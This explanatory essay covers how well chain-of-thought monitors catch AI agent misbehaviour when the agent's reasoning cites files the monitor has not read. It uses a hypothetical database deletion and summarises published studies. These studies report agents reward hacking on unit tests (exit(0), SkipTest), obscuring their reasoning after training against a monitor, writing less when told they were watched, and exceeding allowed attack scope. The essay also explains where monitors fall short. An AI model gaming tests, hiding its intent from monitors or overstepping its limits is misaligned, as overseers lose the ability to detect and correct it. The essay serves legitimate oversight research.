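# Whether chain-of-thought monitoring still works when the reasoning refers to context the monitor has not read

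## What a monitor of an AI's reasoning reads and what it leaves unread

An AI agent is a language model that a developer has connected to tools and given a task with many steps. It can run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages, and after each step it decides what to do next. Each command it issues is a tool call, and whatever the outside system returns (the text of a file, a list of search results, an error message) is the tool result. The agent's context is everything it has received or read during the task, from its first instructions to the latest tool result. Before and between its actions, the agent also works through the task in writing, mostly in ordinary language. Developers call this text the chain of thought, or the reasoning.

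A monitor, usually another language model but sometimes a person, reads some of what an agent produces and judges whether the agent misbehaved. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI models as monitors. Some monitors read only the agent's tool calls and outputs, some read its reasoning, and some read both.

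On a long task, much of an agent's reasoning refers to things outside itself, such as a file the agent opened an hour ago or the output of a database query. A monitor that has not read those things can understand every sentence without knowing whether it is true. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its storage costs. The agent deletes a database called db-7, and its reasoning contains the line "the runbook lists db-7 as retired". (A runbook is the document in which operations staff note what each system is for and how to handle it.) A monitor that has not read the runbook cannot tell from this line whether the agent deleted an unused database or one the company still needed, perhaps with its billing records.

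### Why developers read reasoning at all

The usual argument for monitoring a model's chain of thought comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a type of network in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes the next piece of text. To use a result from a late layer in an early one, the model has to write it down and read it back in. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. Because models learn to write from human text, they mostly use this memory the way people use language.

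Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They also describe a propensity to think out loud, meaning that models often write down their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it. A monitor can use this reasoning too, but it is less dependable because nothing forces the model to keep writing it down.

Another reason is that developers of reasoning models have mostly rewarded the final answer during training and left the reasoning alone, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models wrote "Let's sabotage" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in their reasoning.

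A monitor could ignore all this and watch only what the agent does. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a summary of a UK AI Security Institute report based on 25 expert interviews, calls action-only monitoring a floor. It works when the action alone reveals the harm, but the same command to delete a database can be routine housekeeping or a disaster.

The reasoning is still an incomplete account. Korbak and colleagues wrote that some of a model's thinking never reaches the text, that some dangerous acts need little thought, and that later models might learn to hide theirs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can work out more without writing anything down, and that later training can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. OpenAI treats both as imperfect proxies, but concludes from them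 that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from the UK institute's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than expected.

That erosion is a different problem from the one in the db-7 case, where the reasoning may be entirely honest and the monitor still cannot evaluate it. Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning "and other relevant information", but they do not specify how much other information. In the db-7 case, whether the monitor can evaluate the reasoning depends on how much of that information it reads.

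### Faithful, legible and checkable

Reasoning is faithful when it accurately reports what led the model to its answer or action. It is legible when a reader can follow the text. It is checkable when the monitor has access to something it can test the claims against. Whether a sentence is checkable therefore depends on who is reading it as well as what it says. For example, a monitor can check the line about the runbook only if it has access to the runbook.

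People have long confused how convincing an explanation is with how accurately it reflects a model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and warned that a convincing but inaccurate explanation may be the worst case.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) report an example of legible reasoning that is probably unfaithful in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, the model reasoned that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense, and wrongly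 answered no again. It answered no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 out of 200 to the second.

A monitor with an atlas could confirm every fact in the first answer without learning whether the reasoning was faithful. The problem is visible only when the two answers are compared, because the model drops the argument from hemispheres when it points to yes. Arcuschin and colleagues think the model leans towards one answer and then finds reasons for it, though they allow that the change of wording might instead lead it to recall different facts. The share of question pairs with this pattern ranged from 0.04% to about 13% across 15 models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) still found unfaithful reasoning in cases that nobody had constructed to produce it.

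Reasoning can also be faithful but illegible. Suppose the agent's reasoning before the deletion read "rb s4: d7 rtd, 0 dep, rm ok", and that this was exactly how it reached its decision. A monitor may still be unable to understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same output. Reasoning in a language other than the user's gets the lowest mark for legibility but can still get full marks for coverage. The legibility score does not measure whether the reasoning is correct.

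Now suppose the agent writes its reasoning in plain English, and that this is again exactly how it came to act: "The runbook lists db-7 as retired. Nothing uses a retired database. Deleting it will save storage." This reasoning is faithful and legible, and it should also score well on coverage because it includes every step from premise to deletion. But a monitor without the runbook can't check it, because the case for deletion depends entirely on the first sentence.

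A monitor can have the material it needs to check a piece of reasoning and still miss an error. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's reasoning about whether the code was secure, that model's final answer, and a reference answer. In one case the code set aside memory for two copies of a piece of text. The model under review claimed that null characters inside the text would make the program underestimate its length, so the copies would overflow the memory. All three jurors accepted this claim, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

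Across three models under review, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The jurors were OpenAI models that the company has since surpassed, and Li and colleagues expect newer ones to do better. But the jury had all the information it needed, whereas a monitor that lacks the runbook is missing information it needs, however capable it is.

### Four readers of the same deletion

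The agent could have written its line about db-7 without lying in at least four situations. The runbook may correctly list db-7 as retired. The listing may be out of date, with the billing system still writing to the database every night. The agent may have skimmed an entry that reads "retire once billing has moved". Or the agent may never have opened the runbook, and mistook a guess for something it had read.

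How well a monitor can tell them apart depends on what it can read. Each reader in the table can read everything the readers above it can, and more.

| The monitor has | What it can establish about db-7 | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reasoning only | The agent gives saving storage as its aim and the runbook as its ground | Whether the agent opened the runbook, and whether it went through with the deletion |
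| The tool calls as well | Whether the agent requested the runbook page, and the exact delete command it issued, with or without a backup first | The wording of the page, and whether the command succeeded |
| The tool results as well | Whether the page really lists db-7 as retired, and whether the deletion succeeded | Whether the page was up to date |
| Access to the runbook and the database | When somebody last edited the page, and which programs still use db-7 | Anything that left no trace |

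The tool calls thus expose the guess and the tool results expose the misreading, but a monitor that has read everything the agent read can still miss that the runbook is outdated. If the agent had checked which programs were connected to db-7 before deleting it, the third reader could see the answer in the tool results. An agent that makes such checks is easier to monitor, because without them the third reader has little to go on except the fact that the agent didn't check.

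The fourth reader has to query db-7 before the agent deletes it. After that, a monitor can only use backups and connection logs, if the company kept any. When an act cannot be undone, the monitor's access is most useful after the agent decides to act and before it runs the command.

All four readers in the table get the reasoning as the agent wrote it, which is a generous assumption. Li and colleagues point out that a provider may release a summary instead, and that a summary may drop hedges and second thoughts. For example, "The runbook lists db-7 as retired, though this page looks old" could reach the monitor as "db-7 is retired". The summary would be easier to read but would omit the agent's doubt about whether the page is current.

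A more capable monitor would not make up for the context it has not read. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) helps to show why. It puts an upper limit on one source of a monitor's error and splits that limit into two parts. The information gap is the mismatch between the output the agent would produce, given its input and reasoning, and the output the monitor would predict from the same input and reasoning. The elicitation error is how badly the monitor judges an output when it has both the output and the input. The jury's verdict on the null characters looks like an elicitation error, and Anwar and colleagues write that more capacity or computing time can reduce this kind of error.

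Both parts rest on the assumption that the monitor has the agent's input. That is reasonable for a question and answer, where the input is the question. In the db-7 case, the input includes the runbook page, which the monitor may not have. Anwar and colleagues also note that the information gap vanishes if the monitor uses the agent's own model to make its predictions. That is no longer guaranteed here, because a copy of the agent that has never seen the runbook lacks the same information as any other reader who hasn't seen it.

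### What a monitor may have to decide

People use monitors to catch several kinds of failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions mistakes, unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests for failures that include destructive actions, exceeded permissions and misleading a user about obstacles. For studying how unread material affects a monitor, these failures can be reduced to three questions: what the agent intends, whether its factual premises are true, and whether anyone authorised it to act.

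A monitor's judgment of intent depends least on the cited material, as long as the reasoning is faithful. If an agent writes "Let's sabotage", the monitor can recognize the intent without reading anything else. In the db-7 case, the reasoning shows an agent trying to save money by removing something it believes is unused, whatever the runbook contains. But if the runbook contained the instruction "never delete db-7", the monitor would have to consider whether the agent had misread it or misreported it. The cited material therefore still matters for judging intent, because the monitor can use it to test whether the reasoning is faithful.

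A monitor depends most on context it hasn't read when it checks factual premises. It can catch a premise that contradicts common knowledge or another line of the same reasoning. But if the reasoning falsely says "the runbook lists db-7 as retired", a monitor that hasn't read the runbook can't catch the error this way, because the claim is plausible and contradicts nothing. In practice, a reviewer may simply accept such a premise. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that people reviewing an agent's code also read the agent's own account of what it did and why, and tend to go along with it. The researchers applied hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation to what AI companies have published, so their analysis identifies a weakness but doesn't measure how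 often reviewers go along with the agent's account.

A monitor can sometimes judge whether an action was authorised without reading everything the agent read. It needs to know what the agent was allowed to do, and much of that is in the user's instructions, which are usually short and easy to pass on. In some cases the reasoning is enough. If an agent moves money "because the website instructed me to", the monitor need not read the website, because the website has no authority over the agent. The instruction "Cut storage costs" is harder to judge by, because it neither mentions deletion nor rules it out. Suppose the company lets agents delete retired databases without asking and requires a signature for all others. Whether deleting db-7 was authorised then depends on whether it was retired, which the monitor would have to check in the runbook.

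### Why material goes unread

Developers have ordinary reasons to show a monitor less than the agent saw, and they cannot show it some material even if they want to.

- Cost: Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that a bank which logged every reasoning step and tool call of its agents would find the expense of storing and processing them impractical.
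- Length: in *The Oversight Gap* (2026), which tested monitors on artificial agent sessions of up to 64 turns, two of seven that were near-perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones.
- Privacy: the cited file may hold customer or medical records that the monitor's operator has no right to see, or it may belong to another firm that does not share its data.
- Hostile text: a web page or file can carry instructions meant to mislead any model that reads it, the monitor included, so a developer may decide to hide tool results from the monitor.
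- Summarising: an agent that runs short of room replaces its earlier work with a summary, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI runs a check on its internal coding agents whenever this happens.
- State that nobody logged: if the company never recorded connections to db-7, no monitor can find out afterwards which programs were using it in the hour before the agent deleted it.

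## Reward hacking in coding tasks, where the reasoning itself was the evidence

A monitor that hasn't read an agent's files can still catch misbehaviour if the reasoning reveals it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported a case from the training of a reasoning model that was then OpenAI's most advanced. In some programming tasks, the model worked as an agent on a repository, the collection of files that makes up a piece of software, and had to add a feature so that all the unit tests passed. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the software and checks the result. The agent alternated between reasoning, viewing files and editing them, and earned a reward when the tests passed.

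The agent learned to make tests pass without writing software that works. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. Two hacks spread to nearly all the tasks. In one, the agent used the command exit(0) to end the program before all the tests had run, and a bug let this count as a success. In the other, it made the software raise SkipTest, a signal that causes the testing program to skip a test.

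While the agent trained, OpenAI used an older model, GPT-4o, to look for hacks. GPT-4o read the task and a record of the agent's work, and judged whether the agent had edited the tests, skipped them, or made them pass without writing the feature. Baker and colleagues compared a version of this monitor that read the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final outputs with one that read only the tool calls and final outputs. To score the two versions, they searched the agent's code for text patterns that identify the two widespread hacks. They also tried a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, with the reasoning included.

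| Monitor | Share of exit(0) hacks it caught | Share of SkipTest hacks it caught | Share of both together | Share of its flags that matched one of the two hacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without the reasoning | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o with the reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

The reasoning made the biggest difference for exit(0), probably because programs also use that command for ordinary purposes, whereas SkipTest's purpose is clear from its name. The last column understates the monitors' precision. They looked for any kind of hack, but the column counts a correct flag on a third kind as a mismatch.

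GPT-4o-mini had the same input as GPT-4o but missed most of the hacks. It often failed to return a verdict, so its low score may be a poor measure of how well it understood the reasoning. The result still shows that a plain statement of intent is useful only if the monitor can interpret it and return a verdict.

### Whether the monitor saw the files

Baker and colleagues don't make clear whether the monitor also read the contents of the files that the agent opened. In their appendix, they write that the monitor's prompt included all the agent's reasoning, "tool calls, and outputs". These outputs could include the text returned when the agent opened a file. Elsewhere, though, they write "final outputs", and the same phrase appears in OpenAI's summary of the work, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). The prompt describes the material as thoughts, actions and code patches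 (sets of changes to the code). Most of these descriptions fit a monitor that saw the agent's request for a file and its changes to that file, but not the rest of the file.

A second experiment in the same paper makes this matter less. Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced agent on similar tasks. It could edit the tests, although they had told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This time GPT-4o read only the agent's reasoning, not its actions or outputs. About halfway through training, it was catching almost every cheating solution. It can't have relied on the files' contents, except where the agent repeated them in its reasoning.

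Both results cover only hacks that the researchers knew how to find. They write that many others may have gone unnoticed, although they had not come across many that the monitor missed. They also found monitors less effective against simpler hacks that fool an automatic grader with special formatting or trigger phrases. These hacks take little planning, so the agent may have no reason to write about them.

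### Why the monitor didn't need the files

The agent's reasoning did refer to files. In one session that GPT-4o flagged, the agent noted that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be hard. It then considered how to "fudge" the task by making a function called `verify` always return true.

A monitor can't check the remark about the tests without the test file, but it can object to the plan anyway. The agent is trying to cheat even if it has misread the tests and they check more than that function, in which case the attempt will probably fail. In another session, the agent found a compiled copy of the reference solution that somebody had left in the task by mistake, converted it back into code and used that. A monitor can object to this plan too without opening the file.

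In both sessions the file gave the agent an opportunity, and a monitor can judge a plan to exploit an opportunity without confirming that the opportunity exists. If the agent had cited the file as permission, the monitor would have to open it.

In these tasks, the agent had to write the feature and make every test pass. Under the monitor's prompt, hacking was never acceptable, even if the task was difficult or information was missing, so the monitor did not need to check whether a document in the repository allowed the agent to skip a test.

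The monitor could also mostly trust the agent's statements of intent, because the reward in the main training run did not depend on what the reasoning said. An agent gained nothing by falsely claiming that it planned to cheat, so one that wrote "Let's hack" probably did plan to.

### The same skipped test, with a document as the reason

Suppose an agent skips the test for the part of a program that reads old file formats. Its reasoning might be "This is too hard to write. I'll skip the test so that everything passes." Or it might be "The spec says to skip this test until the new file reader is ready," where the spec is the document that sets out what the program should do. The agent makes the same change to the code in both cases.

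The first version contains everything the monitor needs. The second could come from a careful programmer, because teams do switch off tests for unfinished features. It still shows that the agent skipped the test deliberately, and it identifies the document to look for. But the monitor can't tell whether the spec contains such a line, or whether the line applies to this test. The agent may have read "skip this test on Windows" and overlooked "on Windows", in which case the reasoning is honest but the skip is still wrong. The code patch doesn't help, because it is the same whether or not the spec allows the skip.

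Suppose that 100 sessions contain this sentence, and that the spec allows the skip in 90 of them. A monitor that has only the sentence has to treat all 100 alike. It can flag them all, which catches the ten bad skips but raises 90 false alarms, or pass them all and catch none. Either way, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bad cases it flags and the share of good cases it passes) is 50%, the same as guessing. A better model could improve on this only if the sessions differed in some other way, for example if the agent sounded less sure in the bad ones. Even a weak monitor might get most of them right if it can read the spec and look up the line. This is one advantage of giving a monitor the full record, as OpenAI does for its internal coding agents.

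In the original study, Baker and colleagues show a similar case, a SkipTest hack that GPT-4o missed even when it could read the agent's reasoning. GPT-4o noticed that the agent was skipping tests but concluded that the agent skipped them only for optional features. Whether a feature is optional depends on what the task requires. GPT-4o had the task description, so it may simply have misjudged the requirements, but a monitor that accepts a claim about requirements without checking it would be likely to make the same error.

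Baker and colleagues suggest that a stricter prompt, or a majority vote over several verdicts, would very likely have improved the monitor. A stricter prompt suits tasks in which skipping a test is never legitimate. Where a spec sometimes allows skipping, the same prompt would catch more bad skips but also raise more false alarms. A majority vote can correct occasional slips, but the monitor would be missing the same document for every verdict.

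Their definition of faithfulness also gives a different result here from the definition used so far. They call reasoning faithful with respect to a property of the agent's behaviour if it contains all the information needed to predict that property. By that standard, the sentence about the spec is unfaithful with respect to whether the agent had permission, because a reader can't tell from the sentence whether it did. Yet the sentence may report exactly why the agent skipped the test. Treating missing context and misreported reasons as the same problem would obscure the remedy, which is to give this monitor the spec. Making the agent more candid wouldn't help.

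### How much intent still reaches the page in late 2026

A monitor can read intent from the reasoning only if the agent writes it down. Baker and colleagues saw monitoring fail in 2025 when they penalised an agent for reasoning that triggered the monitor. The agent cheated less than before but still at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one sample, the reasoning looked like ordinary debugging, with several claims about what the code did, and then the agent removed the check from a test. The reasoning no longer stated the intent to cheat, and a monitor would have needed the code to check the claims. OpenAI notes that this kind of hack was possible only because the monitor in that experiment couldn't see the agent's actions. OpenAI advised developers not to train strongly against what models write in their reasoning.

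Even if developers follow that advice, their models' reasoning can become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that new models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If an agent can plan a hack without writing out its reasoning, a monitor may find nothing to flag.

OpenAI's November 2026 study linked this ability to better base models, which are models that developers have not yet trained to reason or follow instructions. OpenAI compared the base models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence for this link. Developers already try to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable, so they may lose visible reasoning without ever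 training against it.

OpenAI found that some changes to model architecture have a similar effect. According to draganover, press reports describe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a looped Transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times. A looped model can pass some results back to earlier layers without writing them down, so it has less need to think out loud.

Developers also measure how well a model can control its reasoning. They give it a problem and an instruction about how to reason, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word, and count how often it complies. A model that can control its reasoning in this way could also keep out anything a monitor would flag. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested 13 models and found that none complied more than 15.4% of the time. Models often noted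 in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, then continued to fail. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to be a major risk for now, and said it would report the measure for new models alongside the kind of results it had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*.

GPT-6 Astra, which came out later that year, scored far higher. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% on the same measure, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. These figures come from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, which summarises OpenAI's own report on the model. OpenAI's findings about the cause have also become less reassuring. In March, it found that reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, reduced control more than tenfold in one small open model.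 In November, it reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase control.

This doesn't mean that Astra hides its plans in 60.9% of cases, because writing in lowercase on request is very different from concealing a hack. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the relationship between control and monitorability as an open question. It cites a study in which some kinds of control predicted whether a model would later obscure its reasoning, but control over letter case did not. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, in some tests in OpenAI's November study, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor.

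Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that somebody was monitoring its reasoning. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning. OpenAI stressed that this does not mean Astra routinely deceives users. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less often, but a model that is harder to monitor could also produce fewer flags for the same behaviour.

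Incriminating reasoning still occurs, however. AISI placed Astra in simulated security exercises that limited which systems it was allowed to attack. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on outside software that other programs depend on. It often acknowledged the limit in its reasoning and exceeded it anyway. Much as GPT-4o used "Let's hack", a monitor that had the instructions could use such a passage as evidence without reading the files or web pages the agent had seen.

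Further training may also recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. The method also helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three benchmarks. If it works on the largest models, developers could use it to make their reasoning show intent again. It would help less with the sentence about the spec, because the information the monitor lacks is in a document.

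For now, a plan to cheat is still strong evidence when it appears in the reasoning, but the findings about Astra make clean reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was in 2025. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. A monitor that finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning therefore has more need to check the agent's actions and the material the agent was working from.

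### When the reasoning omits an influence

Reasoning can leave out an important influence even when nobody has given the model a reason to hide it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to diagnose patients with one of ten thyroid conditions. They studied cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. They then removed the sentence that gave the patient's sex and measured how much less often the model was right. If it was right with probability p₁ with the sentence and p₀ without it, the sentence influenced at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of its correct answers, so a drop from 50% to 40% would mean at least one in five. This lower bound averaged 19% across cases in which removing the sentence lowered the success rate by more than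 eight percentage points, so the figure doesn't describe all patients. Yet the reasoning almost never used the patient's sex as a reason. When Bürger and colleagues added the patient's sex only after the model had settled on an answer, the effect was about 7% of its full size, which suggests that most of the influence passed through the reasoning that failed to mention it.

Giving the monitor more context would not have solved this problem. The patient's sex was in the prompt, and a monitor could read the whole prompt without learning that this detail had affected the diagnosis. The researchers discovered the effect by running the model many times with and without the sentence that gave the patient's sex. The agent that skipped the test does state its reason, and the monitor needs the spec to check it. Rerunning that agent without the spec might confirm that the spec led it to skip the test,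 but wouldn't show whether the agent had read the spec correctly.

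## A data-leak experiment that no single transcript could decide

The thyroid study revealed an unstated influence by comparing runs of one model with and without a single fact. In *The Oversight Gap* (September 2026), Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University also compared runs, but for a different purpose. Xu built cases in which nothing in a transcript, the text of one exchange between a user and an assistant, shows whether the behaviour was good or bad. Xu then measured how much monitors improved when they received the missing information.

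The setting is an AI service that many customers share. A user asks for a personal detail that the service stores about them, such as their delivery address, and the assistant states one. The detail is the user's own if the service works properly, but it may belong to another customer if the service has a fault. The monitor reads the exchange and either approves or blocks it, but it can't see the user's stored record. In 2025 the developers of vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers, fixed a fault of this kind, which could let a request pick up data stored for a different request.

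Whether the assistant leaked something depends on what it would have answered if the other customer's data had been different. Computer scientists call this kind of property a 2-safety hyperproperty, because showing a violation takes two runs. Xu gives other examples, such as whether a model behaves differently when it believes somebody is watching.

### How the two cases came to look the same

Xu used 40 kinds of personal detail, each with four possible values of the same type and format. For each test case, a program picked two of the four values at random and tossed a fair coin to decide which was the user's and which was the other customer's. In a clean case the assistant stated the user's value, and in a leak it stated the other customer's.

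Suppose the detail is a blood type and the four values are A+, B+, AB+ and O+. The sentence "Your blood type is O+" appears in a quarter of the clean cases and a quarter of the leaks, as does the matching sentence for each of the other three types. Nothing else in the exchange differs between clean cases and leaks, so reading it doesn't help a monitor tell them apart.

The coin toss replaced an earlier version in which Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand. Two leading language models checked all 40 pairs and agreed that nobody could recognise a leak from the transcript. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance by blocking large values. Some monitors apparently did this. When they had the user's stored value but no instructions on how to use it, they averaged 90% on the old version and 68.2% on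 the corrected one.

### The highest score any monitor can reach

The bound Xu uses applies to every monitor that reads only the transcript, however capable. It depends on the total variation distance (TV), which measures how much the texts from good runs differ from the texts from bad runs. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between the share of good runs whose text is in the set and the share of bad runs whose text is in it. It is 0 if good and bad runs produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text can come from both.

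To prove the bound, let A be the set of texts that the monitor approves. Write P₀(A) for the share of good runs whose text is in A, and P₁(A) for the share of bad runs whose text is in A. The monitor passes P₀(A) of the good runs and flags 1 − P₁(A) of the bad ones. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The last bracket is the difference between good and bad runs for one particular set, A. TV is the largest such difference for any set, so the bracket can't exceed it. Therefore:

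balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2

A monitor reaches this limit if it approves exactly the texts that are more common in good runs than in bad ones. A monitor that decides partly at random can't do better, because its score is an average of the scores of monitors that follow fixed rules.

Statisticians have long known this result, as Xu acknowledges. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) gives it in another form, in which the two error rates of the best possible test add up to 1 − TV. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) connects it to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about the errors any statistical test must make. Xu adds a set of test cases with a known TV, which lets researchers compare a monitor's actual score with the best score its input allows. In the blood-type example, TV is 0, so the best possible score is 50%.

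The proof applies to any set of texts the monitor might approve. More thinking time or general knowledge, such as what an address looks like, may change which texts it approves, but the limit still holds. To get past it, the monitor needs more information about the particular case, such as the user's record.

### The limit for db-7

The same calculation works for the deleted database, with invented figures. Call a run safe if the agent deletes a database that nobody needs, and harmful if the company still needs it. Suppose the phrase "backup confirmed" appears in the reasoning in 90% of safe runs and 60% of harmful ones, perhaps because agents that check for backups also tend to check other things. If the monitor has only this cue, TV is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the monitor's balanced accuracy can't exceed 50% + 15% = 65%.

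A monitor reaches 65% by passing runs that contain the phrase and flagging the rest. It then passes 90% of the safe runs and catches 40% of the harmful ones. Such a monitor would work poorly if harm is rare. If 10 of 1,000 deletions were harmful, it would catch four of them and raise 99 false alarms.

If the monitor also reads the runbook, and the runbook always correctly lists each database as retired or in use, no text can come from both a safe run and a harmful one. TV then rises to 1 and the limit to 100%. If the runbook is out of date and wrongly lists the database as retired in one in ten harmful runs, TV for the runbook entry is 0.9 and the limit is 95%. The monitor would need access to the database itself to remove the remaining 5%.

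Giving a monitor more material cannot lower the limit on its score, because it could ignore the extra material. Its actual score may still fall if the material distracts it.

### Two names that have to match

The phrase "backup confirmed" was a weak clue, but some claims give a monitor no clue until it reads the file. Suppose there are two databases, db-7 and db-8, and the file lists exactly one of them as retired. In its reasoning, the agent names the database it's about to delete and says it's the retired one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that separate fair coin tosses determine the name in the file and the name in the reasoning.

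| The reasoning names | The file lists as retired | Do they match? | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| db-7 | db-7 | Yes | 25% |
| db-7 | db-8 | No | 25% |
| db-8 | db-7 | No | 25% |
| db-8 | db-8 | Yes | 25% |

Before the monitor reads anything, the chance of a match is 50%. Information theory measures this uncertainty as one bit, the amount resolved by answering a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Whether the monitor then reads "db-7" or "db-8" in the reasoning, the chance is still 50%, so the reasoning alone carries 0 bits about the match. If the monitor also reads the file, it can determine whether the names match and gains the full bit.

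The file alone would be just as useless, because it doesn't show which database the agent chose. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) gives a version of this situation as the standard example of synergy, which means that two sources together carry information that neither carries alone.

Real agents don't choose names at random, so suppose instead that the agent names the right database 90% of the time, whichever one it is. Because a match is now likely, the monitor starts with much less uncertainty, about 0.47 bits. Reading the name still doesn't help it find the one run in ten where the agent was wrong. The reasoning therefore again carries 0 bits about the match, and the file supplies all 0.47. As with the hundred sessions in which an agent cited a spec, the monitor's balanced accuracy stays at 50% without the file.

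### A theory in which the monitor has the prompt

Anwar and colleagues had already applied information theory to monitors in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, from February 2026. Their monitor reads the agent's prompt, X, and its reasoning, Z. It then predicts a property of the output, Y, such as whether the agent's code cheats on its tests. They define uplift as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that has both X and Z, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that has only X. They prove that

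0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the average amount of information that the reasoning gives about Y to a reader who already has the prompt. The formula measures it in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

The proof compares the probabilities that the best monitor assigns to each value of Y before and after it reads the reasoning. The monitor's chance of guessing correctly can't rise by more than the total change in these probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then shows that the average change is at most the square root in the formula.

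This limit is looser than the one with TV. In the invented example, with equal numbers of safe and harmful runs, the phrase "backup confirmed" carries about 0.09 bits, so the formula caps the uplift at 36 percentage points. The true uplift is 15 points, from 50% to 65%.

Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy on a yes-or-no question when the prompt leaves both answers about equally likely. The reasoning must supply at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90%, and 0.919 bits for 99%. A monitor can therefore be right fairly often with only slight clues, but to be right nearly always it needs almost the full bit that would settle the question.

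The two-database example shows how much these quantities depend on the monitor having the prompt. Suppose the file is part of the agent's prompt. The name in the reasoning then gives a monitor that also has the file one full bit about whether the agent is deleting the right database, and its accuracy can rise from 50% to 100%. Without the file, a monitor learns nothing about this from the same reasoning. A developer who measured I(Y; Z | X) would find the reasoning as informative as possible, but that result would not help predict how well a monitor without the file would do.

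The remedy that Anwar and colleagues tested has the same restriction. They trained a small language model on programming tasks in which it could cheat by writing code that passed only the tests it could see. When they rewarded it for passing those tests and satisfying the monitor, it ended up cheating 72% of the time, and the monitor was right in only 28% of cases. After they added a reward for reasoning that makes the output easier to predict, cheating fell to 12% and the monitor's accuracy rose to 89%.

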